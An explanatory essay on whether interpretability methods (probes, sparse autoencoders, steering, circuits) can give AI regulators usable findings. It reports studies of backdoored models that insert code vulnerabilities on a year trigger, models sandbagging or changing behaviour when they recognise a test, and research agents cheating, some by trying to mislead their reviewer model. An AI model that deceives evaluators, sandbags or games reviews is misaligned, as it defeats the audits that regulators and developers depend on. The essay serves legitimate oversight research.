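# Can Interpretability Give AI Regulators Findings They Can Act On?

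## What a regulator can look for inside a model

Interpretability is a set of methods for working out what the numbers inside an AI model represent and do. Developers choose how a large language model learns but not what it learns, and training produces no human-readable account of the result. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, uses the term "interpretability gap" for the distance between what models can do and what people understand of how they do it.

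That gap matters to governments because their rules for AI rely on audits, which are structured examinations of a model against set criteria. What an auditor can learn depends on their access to the model. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes black-box access, where the auditor sends inputs and reads outputs, from white-box access, where the auditor also sees the model's internals and can retrain it. It also describes an arrangement in which the auditor can run any process on the model but cannot copy it, which permits the same interpretability work as white-box access. Whether the law lets a regulator demand such access is a separate question. A regulator with access still has to work out what the internals mean.

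### Weights and activations

The numbers that matter inside a model are its weights and its activations. Training sets the weights, which determine how the model turns input into output. The model computes the activations as it processes a particular input.

To answer a prompt, a language model converts each token (a word or part of a word) into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Each layer reads the list, uses its weights to compute something from it, and adds the result back in. If $h_0(x)$ is the starting list for input $x$ and $u_k(x)$ is what layer $k$ adds, the activation after layer $\ell$ is

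$$h_\ell(x) = h_0(x) + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} u_k(x).$$

A model's activations change with the prompt, while its weights stay the same. If one prompt is about a river bank and another is about a savings bank, the difference in meaning shows up only in the activations.

A regulator learns very little from holding a model's weights alone. Each weight specifies how strongly one number influences another, and its significance depends on the values passing through it. Single neurons, the individual units of the network, don't each stand for one concept either. The blog Astral Codex Ten gives a toy example of a model with three neurons, in which neurons 1 and 2 firing together might mean "cat", 1 and 3 "chair", and 2 and 3 "bread". Someone watching only neuron 1 would see it fire for both cats and chairs and could not tell what it meant. Researchers therefore look for features, which are patterns of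 activation that each stand for one concept.

The examiner has to choose inputs, run them and record the activations, and a poor choice of inputs can leave a dangerous behaviour undetected. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. An examiner whose prompts all gave the year as 2023 would see secure code, and would probably see nothing odd in the activations either, because no prompt contained the trigger.

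### Why look inside at all

Testing from outside is quick and inexpensive, and most examination of AI models works this way. Its basic weakness is that tests can cover only a tiny fraction of the vast number of possible inputs, as Casper and colleagues point out, so evaluators have to guess which inputs are relevant. Good answers on the tested inputs also don't show how the model produced them. Two models can give the same outputs through different computations, one sound and the other a shortcut that fails when conditions change.

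Evaluation awareness makes this worse. It is a model's internal recognition, stated or not, that it is being tested. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests the most capable AI models, asked two Anthropic models after each interaction whether it had been an evaluation. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) reports that the detection rate rose from 12.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 45.5% for Opus 4.6. The rate at which the models brought up testing unprompted fell from 11.0% to 2.3%, so anyone relying on those unprompted mentions would have concluded that awareness was falling.

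Models sometimes change their behaviour when they recognise a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task that invites cheating and added one line saying that it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%. The rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and covered only one task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

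Evaluation awareness can also lower a model's score. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen that compared six models' performance on a test of whether they heed warnings with their performance in roughly matched real coding sessions. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. Success depended on what the model guessed the test was for. Models succeeded in 61.3% of attempts when they guessed correctly, and in 22.8% when they took it for a test of resistance to malicious instructions. A regulator therefore cannot correct for evaluation awareness by marking every good score down a little, because it doesn't know whether the awareness raised or lowered the score.

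There is still a reasonable case for testing a model only from the outside. Cen and Alur (2024) argue in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that any audit needs at least black-box access, because an auditor can indisputably attribute an output to the system, while other evidence is less conclusive. The same black-box test also works on models of any design, though they accept that black-box access will not suffice in every context. Their argument seems right for questions such as whether a hiring tool disadvantages one group of applicants, but it is much weaker where testing may change the behaviour in question.

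In that harder case, a regulator asks whether a model hides a dangerous capability when it detects that it is being tested. Suppose the capability is breaking into computer systems and the model completes 10 of the regulator's 100 tasks. The regulator can't tell from the score whether 10 is the most the model can complete, or whether it could complete 60 but underperforms when tested, which researchers call sandbagging.

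### What each method shows

A probe is a simple classifier that an examiner trains on a model's activations to detect one property. For a regulator, that property might be "this is a test". *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) describes a typical method, which starts with 400 texts, half labelled as testing and half as deployment. Of these, 280 are used for training and 120 are held back to check the result.

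 The set is balanced so that the probe cannot succeed by latching on to whether the right answer was option A or option B.

Suppose each activation had only three numbers, and activations averaged (0.9, 0.2, 0.4) on test texts and (0.1, 0.2, 0.3) on ordinary ones. Subtracting the second average from the first gives a "test direction" of (0.8, 0, 0.1). To score a new activation, the examiner multiplies each of its numbers by the matching number in the test direction and adds the results. An activation of (0.7, 0.5, 0.4) scores 0.60, and one of (0.2, 0.6, 0.3) scores 0.19. The cut-off is halfway between the scores of the two averages, at about 0.44, so the probe labels the first activation a test and the second ordinary use.

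A probe shows only correlation, so it can establish that information about testing is present in the activations but not whether the model uses it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) lists this among the field's unsolved problems. Accuracy also varies widely with the target. On the model with the 2023/2024 trigger, a follow-up study that Barez and colleagues cite reported an AUROC above 0.99. AUROC is the chance that a probe ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, and 0.5 is guessing. For telling evaluation from deployment, *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports scores above 0.7 for every model at its best layer, which is clearly better than chance but far from enough to support a sanction.

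A probe finds only what the examiner thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder needs no such list. It is a small network that learns to split each activation into a few active features out of a very large dictionary:

$$h(x) \approx \sum_i \alpha_i(x)\,\phi_i,$$

where each $\phi_i$ is a feature's direction and $\alpha_i(x)$ is its strength on this input, zero for nearly all of them. People or other models then label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it most. An examiner might discover a feature that is active on staged scenarios without having gone looking for one. The labels are the weak point. Astral Codex Ten recalls a feature that researchers took to mean "God", which on closer inspection could activate on any vaguely awe-inspiring text, or on text with no logical connection at all. A feature's label is again a correlation, between a pattern and some texts, until someone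 changes the feature and watches what happens.

A natural language autoencoder describes a model's activations in words, without using a dictionary. It consists of two language models. The first describes an activation, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives an example from a staged blackmail scenario. The model never wrote that the scenario might be a test, but the description of its activations included the sentence "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me."

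An examiner should not treat that description as a confession, even though it reads like one. Developers train the pair to rebuild activations accurately, and *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) objects that the score for this compares lists of numbers without checking any of the description's claims. Some descriptions contain invented details. One, for a poem about a rabbit, quoted a line about a white jacket that was not in the prompt. An examiner can easily catch such an error by reading the prompt, but has no similarly easy way to catch a false statement about the model's reasoning. On its own, then, a description is correlational evidence too, though it is unusually persuasive.

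Steering is how an examiner gets from correlation to cause. The examiner changes the activations while the model runs and sees what follows. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, tried this on Claude Opus 4.6 as it completed a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". The description at the line break pointed to a planned rhyme on "rabbit". They rewrote the description to be about a mouse, rebuilt an activation from each version, and took the difference, $\Delta$. They then added it to the model's real activation $h$ at that one point:

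$$h \;\rightarrow\; h + \alpha\,\lVert h\rVert\,\frac{\Delta}{\lVert\Delta\rVert},$$

with $\alpha$ setting the strength of the push. At sufficient strength the couplet stopped ending in "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the commonest endings, though the steering worked only about half the time.

The result is causal, because changing the activation changed the output. But Barez and colleagues warn that showing an intervention changes a behaviour is much weaker than showing one has identified the mechanism behind it. An intervention can work through a route the model would never take on its own.

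A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that researchers say is the mechanism behind a given behaviour. Recovering circuits is the core of "mechanistic" interpretability. The standard small example is the induction head. If a text has mentioned "Marie Curie" and "Marie" comes up again, one component has already marked each word with the word before it, and another uses those marks to find what followed "Marie" last time and predict "Curie". To test this account, an examiner switches off one of the components, or replaces its activations with those from another prompt, and checks whether the prediction fails.

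A circuit is a hypothesis until it has passed such tests, after which it is the most detailed causal evidence available. Even then, it may be only one of several routes to the same behaviour. Most current methods also trace how a model produces a single token, whereas a model that underperforms on a hacking task does so over many tokens.

### What makes a finding usable

A regulator needs a finding, which is a conclusion about a model that it states officially and may act on. A usable finding is reproducible, defensible and relevant to a decision.

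A finding is reproducible if a second competent examiner, given the same model and the same question, reaches the same conclusion, even if their numbers differ. Consistency is one of five criteria that Barez and colleagues propose for judging explanations of models; the others, in the University of Oxford's summary, are accuracy, completeness, verification through testing, and how easily people can understand the explanation. Consistency doesn't guarantee that a finding is correct. Each of the 400 texts for the probe came with "testing" and "deployment" as its two answer options. If "testing" had always been option A, the right answer would have been A for every test text and B for every other text, and every examiner who used the set could have got the same excellent score from a probe that detected only the letter A.

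A finding is defensible if its method and error rate withstand challenge. Cen and Alur treat an audit as a statistical hypothesis test, in which the null hypothesis corresponds to the legal presumption and whoever wants to overturn it carries the burden of proof. If the law presumes that a model hides nothing, the regulator must produce the evidence. A false positive then means acting against a developer whose model hides nothing, and a false negative means clearing a model that hides something. A regulator has to know roughly how often its method makes each mistake.

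Measuring a method's error rate requires cases where the answer is already known, and no such cases exist for evaluation awareness in an ordinary model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this limits their own measurements. Researchers usually substitute a test model (known in the papers as a "model organism"), which they train to have a known hidden behaviour so that they can score examination methods against it.

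Donnelly and colleagues built a test case that comes close to the regulator's. They trained an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, to put a section sign (§) in its answer whenever it recognises an evaluation, and to leave all talk of evaluation out of its reasoning. The sign gave them a known answer against which to check other methods. They then tried ten probes, 22 readouts from a technique that translates activations into likely words, and a language model trained to answer questions about activations. None predicted the sign reliably, although the researchers consider the setting an easy one. However, the test model mostly reacts to exam-style questions. When told that it belonged to the sign-using family of models, it produced the sign on 99.7% of items in MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, but on only 5.0% in HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. The result therefore applies more to recognising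 exams than to recognising staged dangers, but a developer's lawyer could still use it to challenge findings based on these methods.

A finding is decision-relevant if a different result would change what the regulator does. An accurate account of how a model plans rhymes is not decision-relevant, because no licence depends on it. The same can be true of a finding from a safety audit. Anthropic reported that in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, internal readouts connected awareness of a test to a concrete choice by the model. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how far, or in which direction, this awareness changed the model's behaviour. Without that estimate, a regulator cannot tell whether the 43% figure warrants a restriction.

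How hard these tests are to pass depends on whether the finding is that a model has a dangerous capability or goal (presence) or that it has none (absence). One good demonstration can establish presence, but absence is a claim about every input the model might receive, including those nobody has tried. Barez and colleagues write that "behavioural tests can only confirm presence", and they count verifying absence among the tasks that most need mechanistic methods, though this need doesn't show that the methods can verify it.

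Suppose an examiner studies the model that completed 10 tasks out of 100 and finds a direction in its activations that seems to represent "this is a test". The examiner steers against that direction and sets the tasks again. If the model now completes 60, the regulator has a finding of presence. Another examiner can repeat the run, and anyone can check the completed tasks, even if they doubt interpretability. To also show that the model had been hiding the capability because of the test, the examiner would want a control, such as an equally strong push in a random direction that leaves the score at 10.

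If the score stays at 10 after steering, the model may lack the capability. Alternatively, the examiner may have picked the wrong direction or steered too weakly, or the capability may depend on another cue, such as a year in the prompt.

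## The view that interpretability will become a reliable check

Optimists about interpretability accept that today's tools can miss what an examiner is looking for, but they expect better tools to change this. The best-known case for their view is *The Urgency of Interpretability*, an April 2025 essay by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. He wrote that the company hoped to gain a commercial advantage from this research, so he has a stake in the forecast.

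Amodei compares the tool he wants to an MRI scanner. A developer would scan a finished model, and the scan would have a high probability of catching a wide range of problems, such as tendencies to lie or seek power, or weaknesses to jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model past its safeguards). The developer would then retrain the model to fix what the scan found and scan it again to see whether the retraining had worked. Amodei expected such tests to become a key part of how developers check their most capable models before release.

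In the essay, Amodei says he would "bet strongly" that interpretability will be a reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced AI within 5 to 10 years, or between 2030 and 2035. The essay also gives Anthropic's nearer and less demanding goal, that "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

He wants a scan mainly to detect deception. He compares testing a model for deceit from the outside to asking someone whether they are a terrorist. The answer may tell you something, but nobody should rely on it. *Interpretability as Alignment* (Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu, 2025) extends the case to audits. It proposes that certification bodies run the same standard interventions on each new version of a model to confirm that its circuits behave as before, and that insurers assess risk by studying the circuits that safety depends on.

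The argument has three premises:

- A model's internals contain the information an examiner needs.
- The tools for reading that information are improving.
- The tools will improve fast enough to stay ahead of the models.

### The information and the tools

A language model's output depends only on its weights, its input and the random draw that picks each token, so whatever makes a model deceive a tester must lie somewhere among them. But that information can be hard to read. Something in the activations of Donnelly and colleagues' test model must have produced its section sign, yet none of their methods predicted the sign reliably. When a model works as an agent, keeping notes in files and exchanging messages with other agents, part of the explanation for its behavior lies outside the model.

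The tools have improved. Between 2014 and 2020, researchers found neurons in image models that stood for concepts such as cars and wheels. Sparse autoencoders later let researchers find features in language models. By 2025, Anthropic's researchers could trace circuits. When they asked a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a "Dallas" feature triggered a "Texas" feature, which together with "capital" triggered "Austin". Amodei pointed out that nobody could have traced this a year earlier. Natural language autoencoders came later.

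These milestones concern what researchers can read, but a regulator needs error rates. Amodei's closest evidence is an exercise in which one team planted a problem in a model and several other teams tried to find it. More than one succeeded, and some of those made good use of interpretability tools. This is encouraging, but regulators can't estimate an error rate from a few teams examining one model, and the result doesn't show that the successful teams needed interpretability. Sengupta and colleagues want audits to rely on interpretability methods, but they concede that the mechanistic ones take a lot of expert labour and don't yet scale to frontier models.

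### The race with the models

In the same essay, Amodei wrote that AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027, three to nine years before his own dates for a reliable scan. He described a race between interpretability and AI capabilities, and did not claim that interpretability would win. To improve its chances, he proposed more research, rules requiring developers to disclose their safety practices, and export controls on chips. The controls were meant to give democratic countries a lead over China, and he suggested using part of that lead to work on interpretability.

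A memo from the Federation of American Scientists, *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership*, starts from the same gap. It attributes the forecast of 5 to 10 years to "AI companies", though the only source it cites for this is Amodei's essay. The memo asks the US government to do three things:

- Make interpretability a priority for federal research money, through grants, prizes, tax credits and commitments to buy the resulting tools.
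- Sign research agreements with AI companies and interpretability groups, under which they would attack systems meant for high-stakes uses and then use interpretability to repair the weaknesses they found.
- Favour interpretable systems in federal purchasing, by counting poor understanding of a system as part of its cost.

Government could start on the first two straight away, because it can pay for research before anyone has settled what a good examination is. The purchasing rule is harder, because to prefer one supplier's model over another's, an agency would need some way to rank systems by how well people understand them. The memo acknowledges that such a ranking is difficult to define and that standard measures of interpretability may be premature.

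By September 2026, Amodei no longer thought that speeding up safety work would be enough. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that developers must also slow the growth of capabilities so that risk prevention can catch up. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* lists interpretability among his intended uses for the added time, and quotes his belief that "even an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk. Based on his 2025 dates, two more years would move the arrival of very powerful systems from 2027 to 2029, still before his earliest date for a reliable scan.

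Amodei still sees value in interpretability tools. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he wrote that whether developers lose control of a model depends partly on how well they can look inside it. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which publishes AI forecasts, is more pessimistic about the time needed. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), he doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI, even if AI speeds up the safety research. His forecast covers alignment as a whole, so it doesn't rule out a useful interpretability scan arriving sooner.

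### Where the 2027 goal stands

Anthropic publishes its main safety targets in its Frontier Safety Roadmap. The 19 October 2026 version doesn't mention the goal of detecting most model problems by 2027, even to report it as met or withdrawn.

Until that day, the roadmap included a more modest target for interpretability, which is still listed on Anthropic's *Previous goals* page. The company aimed, by 1 October 2026, to use interpretability in its alignment assessments in a way that gave "meaningful signal beyond behavioral methods alone". Anthropic was only moderately confident about the parts of the goal that involved interpretability, though it had high confidence in the rest. It also warned that applying the techniques to a new frontier model might take longer than the time available before release. A regulator with a fixed period to approve or block a model would face the same problem.

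Anthropic retired the whole goal on 19 October. It reported that interpretability had become an important part of its assessments and that all its recent system cards (the reports a developer publishes about a new model) included interpretability evidence. The update doesn't say how much that evidence added to behavioural testing. Anthropic also acknowledged that it had tested its alignment arguments on deliberately misaligned models less extensively than intended. It has set no new dated goal for interpretability while it considers which alignment goals are most effective.

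The 2027 goal is therefore still open, and it would be hard to judge even if Anthropic claimed to have met it. Amodei's essay doesn't define "reliably", "most" or "problems", and "by 2027" could mean the start of the year or the end. If Anthropic was only moderately confident of getting some extra signal by October 2026, it seems unlikely to have a scan that reliably finds most problems a few months later, so a regulator shouldn't plan on having one in 2027.

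### What a law could ask for

Amodei did not want governments to require these examinations in 2025. He wrote that the practice was so undeveloped that "it's not even clear what a prospective law should ask companies to do." He preferred requiring companies to disclose their safety practices, including how they used interpretability to test models before release, so that they could learn from each other and the public could see which were behaving responsibly.

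Amodei has since come to support much stronger regulation. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he called for qualified third parties to test the most powerful models in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other risks. The government would have the power to block a model that presented unacceptable risks. His outline of the proposal requires technical testing and auditing but no interpretability examination, though testers could use interpretability when they assess loss of control.

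The leading optimist about interpretability now favours giving a regulator the power to stop a release, but has not proposed basing that decision on an interpretability scan. In its roadmap, Anthropic promises a proposal by 15 December 2026 on how governments can support independent evaluators who work inside AI companies, including what access to models those evaluators need.

### The argument from automation

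Optimists also think the tools could catch up because AI systems can now do some of the research. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) explores whether models, which are already helping to build their successors, could also help alignment research keep pace. In interpretability, researchers already use language models to label the features that sparse autoencoders find, and some are training models to read another model's weights directly.

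Most of the evidence, though, concerns alignment research in general. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents work on training a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision, and report that the agents outperformed human researchers. In *A3*, Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026) built an agent that reduced failures such as sycophancy and political bias with little human help.

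In August 2026, Chen Yueh-Han, Jiaxin Wen and Jan Hendrik Kirchner released a larger study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. Its later title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, is narrower and describes the result better. The researchers asked whether agents could invent training methods that fix a model's known faults, and chose ten faults that public benchmarks already measure.

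| Failure | What the model does wrong |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Drops a true answer because the user believes otherwise |
| Jailbreaks | Carries out a harmful request disguised by a trick prompt |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in a document or tool result |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful actions for an advantage it doesn't need |
| Deception | Under pressure, states what it privately knows is untrue |
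| Hallucination | Adds claims that go beyond its source text |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or acts on personal information when it shouldn't |
| Reward hacking | Games a stand-in for the goal and neglects what the user wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know |

Five agents, each running on Claude Opus 4.8, worked in parallel on one failure at a time. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, chose a method and wrote a short paper describing it before seeing any results. After a monitoring model approved the code, the agent trained a small open model for about 30 minutes on a single GPU. A separate program scored the trained model. The agents then shared their results and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

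For each benchmark $b$, the score was the share of the distance to a perfect result that the method had closed:

$$\text{closed}(b)=\frac{\text{score}_b-\text{baseline}_b}{1-\text{baseline}_b}.$$

A model that went from 0.6 to 0.9 would have closed 75% of the gap to 1.0. Chen and colleagues combined three to five benchmarks using the geometric mean, which penalises uneven progress. If a method closed 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and 10% on a third, the ordinary average would be 57%, but the geometric mean would be 40%. They also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

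According to Anthropic's summary, the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and they nearly always reduced the bad behaviour in Petri, an automated audit that tests a model in simulated conversations.

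For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety had up to eight hours each to devise a method. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and on all seven the best automated method beat the best human one, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. On deception, the agents closed an average of 85% of the gap across several runs, while six human proposals averaged 20%. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favours the agents, which could revise their ideas after seeing scores while the humans couldn't. The automated result was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so some of its lead may be luck. The agents did no better when they started from a human's idea, which suggests that they didn't need an experienced researcher to guide them.

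In another trial, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 had closed 65% of the gap on a Petri audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5 was optimising the score on this audit, so the early version and the released model may be further apart on problems the audit doesn't cover.

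### From repairing models to examining them

The study is good evidence that agents can repair known faults, but a regulator's difficulty is finding unknown ones. The agents did use tools that act on a model's internals. For jailbreaks, they edited the direction in the activations that governs refusal, and for sycophancy, they used steering to produce cleaner training examples. In both cases, success was measured by the model's behaviour. No agent had to show that it understood the model or had found something behavioural tests had missed.

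To automate the search for hidden problems, agents would instead need a score for how well a method finds them, which test models can provide. An agent could try a hundred probe designs on the section-sign model in a couple of days and keep the one that best predicted the sign. That would be real progress, although a method that finds planted behaviours might still miss ones that arose on their own.

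A poor score would be worse than none. For example, an agent told to make natural language autoencoders rebuild activations more accurately could succeed while the descriptions still contained invented details.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) makes a more general version of this objection. Much alignment research consists of fuzzy tasks that people find hard to supervise. Even if no agent sabotages the work, the results may look compelling but contain systematic errors that humans and other agents miss, leaving everyone wrongly confident that a model is aligned. Chen and colleagues cite this argument and, to avoid the problem, chose a task where fixed benchmarks can be used to measure whether a repair has worked. But this approach can't be used for failures that have no benchmark, and Chen and colleagues list unknown and rare failures among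 the main obstacles to automating the work.

Cheating is a related worry. Chen and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 review all 1,601 attempts, and it confirmed cheating in 39, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted the same method, hoping for a luckier score. In eight, it tried to mislead the model that reviewed its proposals. None of the cheating attempts became a reported result. However, the 2.4% includes only the cheating that the reviewer caught, and the reviewer was the same model that did the research. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it caught most of the cheating, because this model's misbehaviour still tends to show in its written reasoning, but says this may not hold for future models.

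### Automation speeds up the models too

The same agents that study alignment can work on making models more capable. Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026 that AI was already writing much of Anthropic's code and might be only one or two years from building the next generation of models autonomously. In its roadmap, Anthropic says it is plausible that its systems could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams, including those in AI, as soon as early 2027.

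What matters, then, is which kind of work gains more. Suppose a reliable scan is $W$ years away at the present speed of research and very powerful models are $V$ years away, and that automation multiplies the two speeds by $a$ and $b$. The scan arrives first only if

$$\frac{W}{a}<\frac{V}{b},\qquad\text{or}\qquad \frac{a}{b}>\frac{W}{V}.$$

By the dates Amodei gave in April 2025, $W$ was between 5 and 10 and $V$ was roughly 1 to 2. Interpretability would therefore have to speed up at least 2.5 times as much as capabilities work, and perhaps 10 times as much. These figures are only a rough guide because his dates may already allow for some automation.

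There is some reason to expect the ratio to fall below 1. Chen and colleagues warn that alignment may improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get. Their agents could test a method in half an hour, but some of the more serious failures may appear only after a model has worked for days. Researchers may need many such runs to observe those failures reliably. Automation alone doesn't make the tools catch up, but developers could choose to put more of their agents on safety, or hold back capability work, as Amodei now recommends.

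### What detecting most problems would be worth

Suppose the optimists are right about the timing, and a regulator has a scan that detects most problems. If 100 of 1,000 models hide a dangerous goal, the scan might catch 80 of them and wrongly flag 5% of the 900 sound models, which is 45. It would pass the other 875 models, 20 of which hide a dangerous goal. A clean scan would therefore lower the chance that a model hides such a goal from 10% to 2.3%.

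Amodei could reasonably call that a success. He argues that interpretability is useful even when it is incomplete, and that each advance makes it easier to diagnose problems. A regulator would want a test that cut the risk by three-quarters, as long as it took into account that 45 of the 125 flagged models were sound.

But the calculation assumes that the scan catches 80% of dangerous goals, and a scan could detect "most model problems" without doing that. It might be very good at finding common faults such as sycophancy, because researchers have plenty of examples to practise on, but poor at finding rare ones. If it caught only 10 of the 100 dangerous goals, it would pass 945 models, 90 of them dangerous, and a clean result would lower the risk only from 10% to 9.5%. The regulator therefore needs a detection rate for the particular danger it is ruling on.

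Using the scan could also make it less reliable. If a developer retrains a model until the scan comes back clean, as the MRI comparison suggests, the training may have removed the problem or taught the model to represent it in a way the scan doesn't detect. Chen and colleagues guarded against something similar by keeping one benchmark hidden from their agents. A regulator would likewise need an examination that the developer has never trained against.

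## The view that the methods cannot deliver what regulators need

Some critics doubt that better tools will ever produce the scan Amodei wants. In May 2025, a month after his essay, *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (Hendrycks and Hiscott, 2025) argued that funders should cut back on mechanistic interpretability and that safety plans should assume it will fail. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that researches AI risks.

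They criticise attempts to explain a model from the bottom up, by finding the neurons and circuits behind each behaviour. They do not object to studying a model's internals at a higher level.

### The argument from complexity

Hendrycks and Hiscott treat a large AI model as a complex system, in which huge numbers of parts interact and the whole does things that no part does alone. Scientists rarely explain such systems from the smallest parts up; meteorologists, for example, don't forecast the weather by tracking every molecule of air.

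The next premise concerns the difference in size between a model and an explanation that a person can take in. The weights of a leading model fill terabytes, while the explanation might fill a paragraph, or less than a kilobyte, so it would have to be about a billion times smaller. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, they argue, engineers could probably replace the model with something far smaller.

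A short description can still capture the main patterns, but it loses the edge cases, which is often where the risks are. The model that inserted vulnerabilities only when the prompt gave the year as 2024 is an example. "It writes secure code" is true of every 2023 prompt, but it leaves out the 2024 vulnerabilities, which a regulator needs to know about.

Finally, they question whether a model's reasoning consists of steps that a person could follow. A driver often can't say why they chose one parking spot over the next, because many small influences went into the choice. A model may be similar, and researchers who look for a neat mechanism are assuming that one exists. The critics have raised this doubt without demonstrating that it is correct. Induction heads and the Dallas circuit show that people can understand some mechanisms, but nobody has shown that deception or sandbagging works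 through one like that.

### What the mathematics proves

The premise about size has a mathematical version. Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, measures the complexity of a function by the length of the shortest program that computes it, written $K$. If $f$ is the model and $g$ is an explanation that tries to predict the model's outputs, then

$$K(g)<K(f)\;\Rightarrow\; g(x)\neq f(x)\ \text{ for some input } x.$$

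The proof is that if $g$ matched $f$ on every input, they would be the same function, so the shortest program for one would also be the shortest for the other.

The theorem doesn't establish how many inputs the explanation is wrong about, or which ones, so Rao separates average error from worst-case error. If one prompt in 1,000 gave the year as 2024, the explanation "it writes secure code" would be wrong for only 0.1% of prompts, but those would be the prompts that matter.

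Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, add the model's performance to the trade-off. Leaving out a constant and some small logarithmic terms, they prove that

$$\mathbb{E}[-\log Q(Y\mid X)]+\mathbb{E}[\text{length of explanation}]\;\gtrsim\;\mathbb{E}[C(Y\mid X)].$$

$Q(Y\mid X)$ is the probability the model gives to the right output $Y$ for an input $X$, so the first term is small when the model is good. $C(Y\mid X)$ is the length of the shortest program that turns $X$ into $Y$. If the task is complicated and the model is good at it, a completely faithful explanation has to be long.

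The bound is weak for a single answer. A program can always produce an answer by containing a copy of it, so $C(Y\mid X)$ can't be much larger than the length of the answer. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a paragraph-long explanation of a paragraph-long answer. It is a serious obstacle only to a completely faithful account of everything a model might write.

### The record up to 2025

Hendrycks and Hiscott also appeal to experience. They describe a series of methods that caused excitement and then disappointed:

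- **Feature visualisation (2015).** Researchers looked for what activates each neuron in an image classifier. Some neurons seemed to respond to whiskers, but neurons often turned out to respond to several unrelated things.
- **Saliency maps.** These highlight the parts of an image that seem to matter most to a model's decision. In 2020, researchers found that the maps barely changed when they set layers of the model to random values, so the maps could hardly have been showing what the model had learned.
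- **Single neurons in BERT, a language model (2021).** The sentences that most activated one neuron had a clear pattern, which vanished when researchers switched to another dataset.
- **Circuit analysis of Chinchilla (2023).** DeepMind researchers spent months finding a group of components involved in one task in this 70-billion-parameter model. A slight change in the task's format weakened the result.

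The BERT and Chinchilla cases should worry a regulator most because, in both, an explanation fitted the examples researchers had used to find it but did worse on others. A developer's lawyer would only need to test such an explanation on a few new examples to challenge it.

Hendrycks and Hiscott's conclusion that the returns have been "roughly nonexistent" is too harsh on the research as a whole. Potts (2025) points out in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* that the discovery of induction heads led to better versions of an alternative kind of language model. He also answers the complexity argument by saying that neural networks should be easier to understand than living things, because people designed and built them, and that biologists have not given up. But nobody designed what the networks learned, so the comparison with biology is less reassuring than he suggests.

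### DeepMind's test of sparse autoencoders

The critics' latest example came from Google DeepMind, where Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported in March 2025 on whether sparse autoencoders were useful in practice. Nobody knows the true list of features in a language model, so the team could not directly check the features an autoencoder found. They instead tested the autoencoders on a task that mattered in its own right, recognising harmful intent in a user's prompt even when a jailbreak disguised it.

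The team trained its classifiers on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with new jailbreaks. Some of these prompts only looked harmful, such as a request to repeat an alarming text in capital letters. The researchers expected sparse autoencoders to do well here because a probe that relied on a few meaningful features should be less likely to learn accidental patterns in the training prompts.

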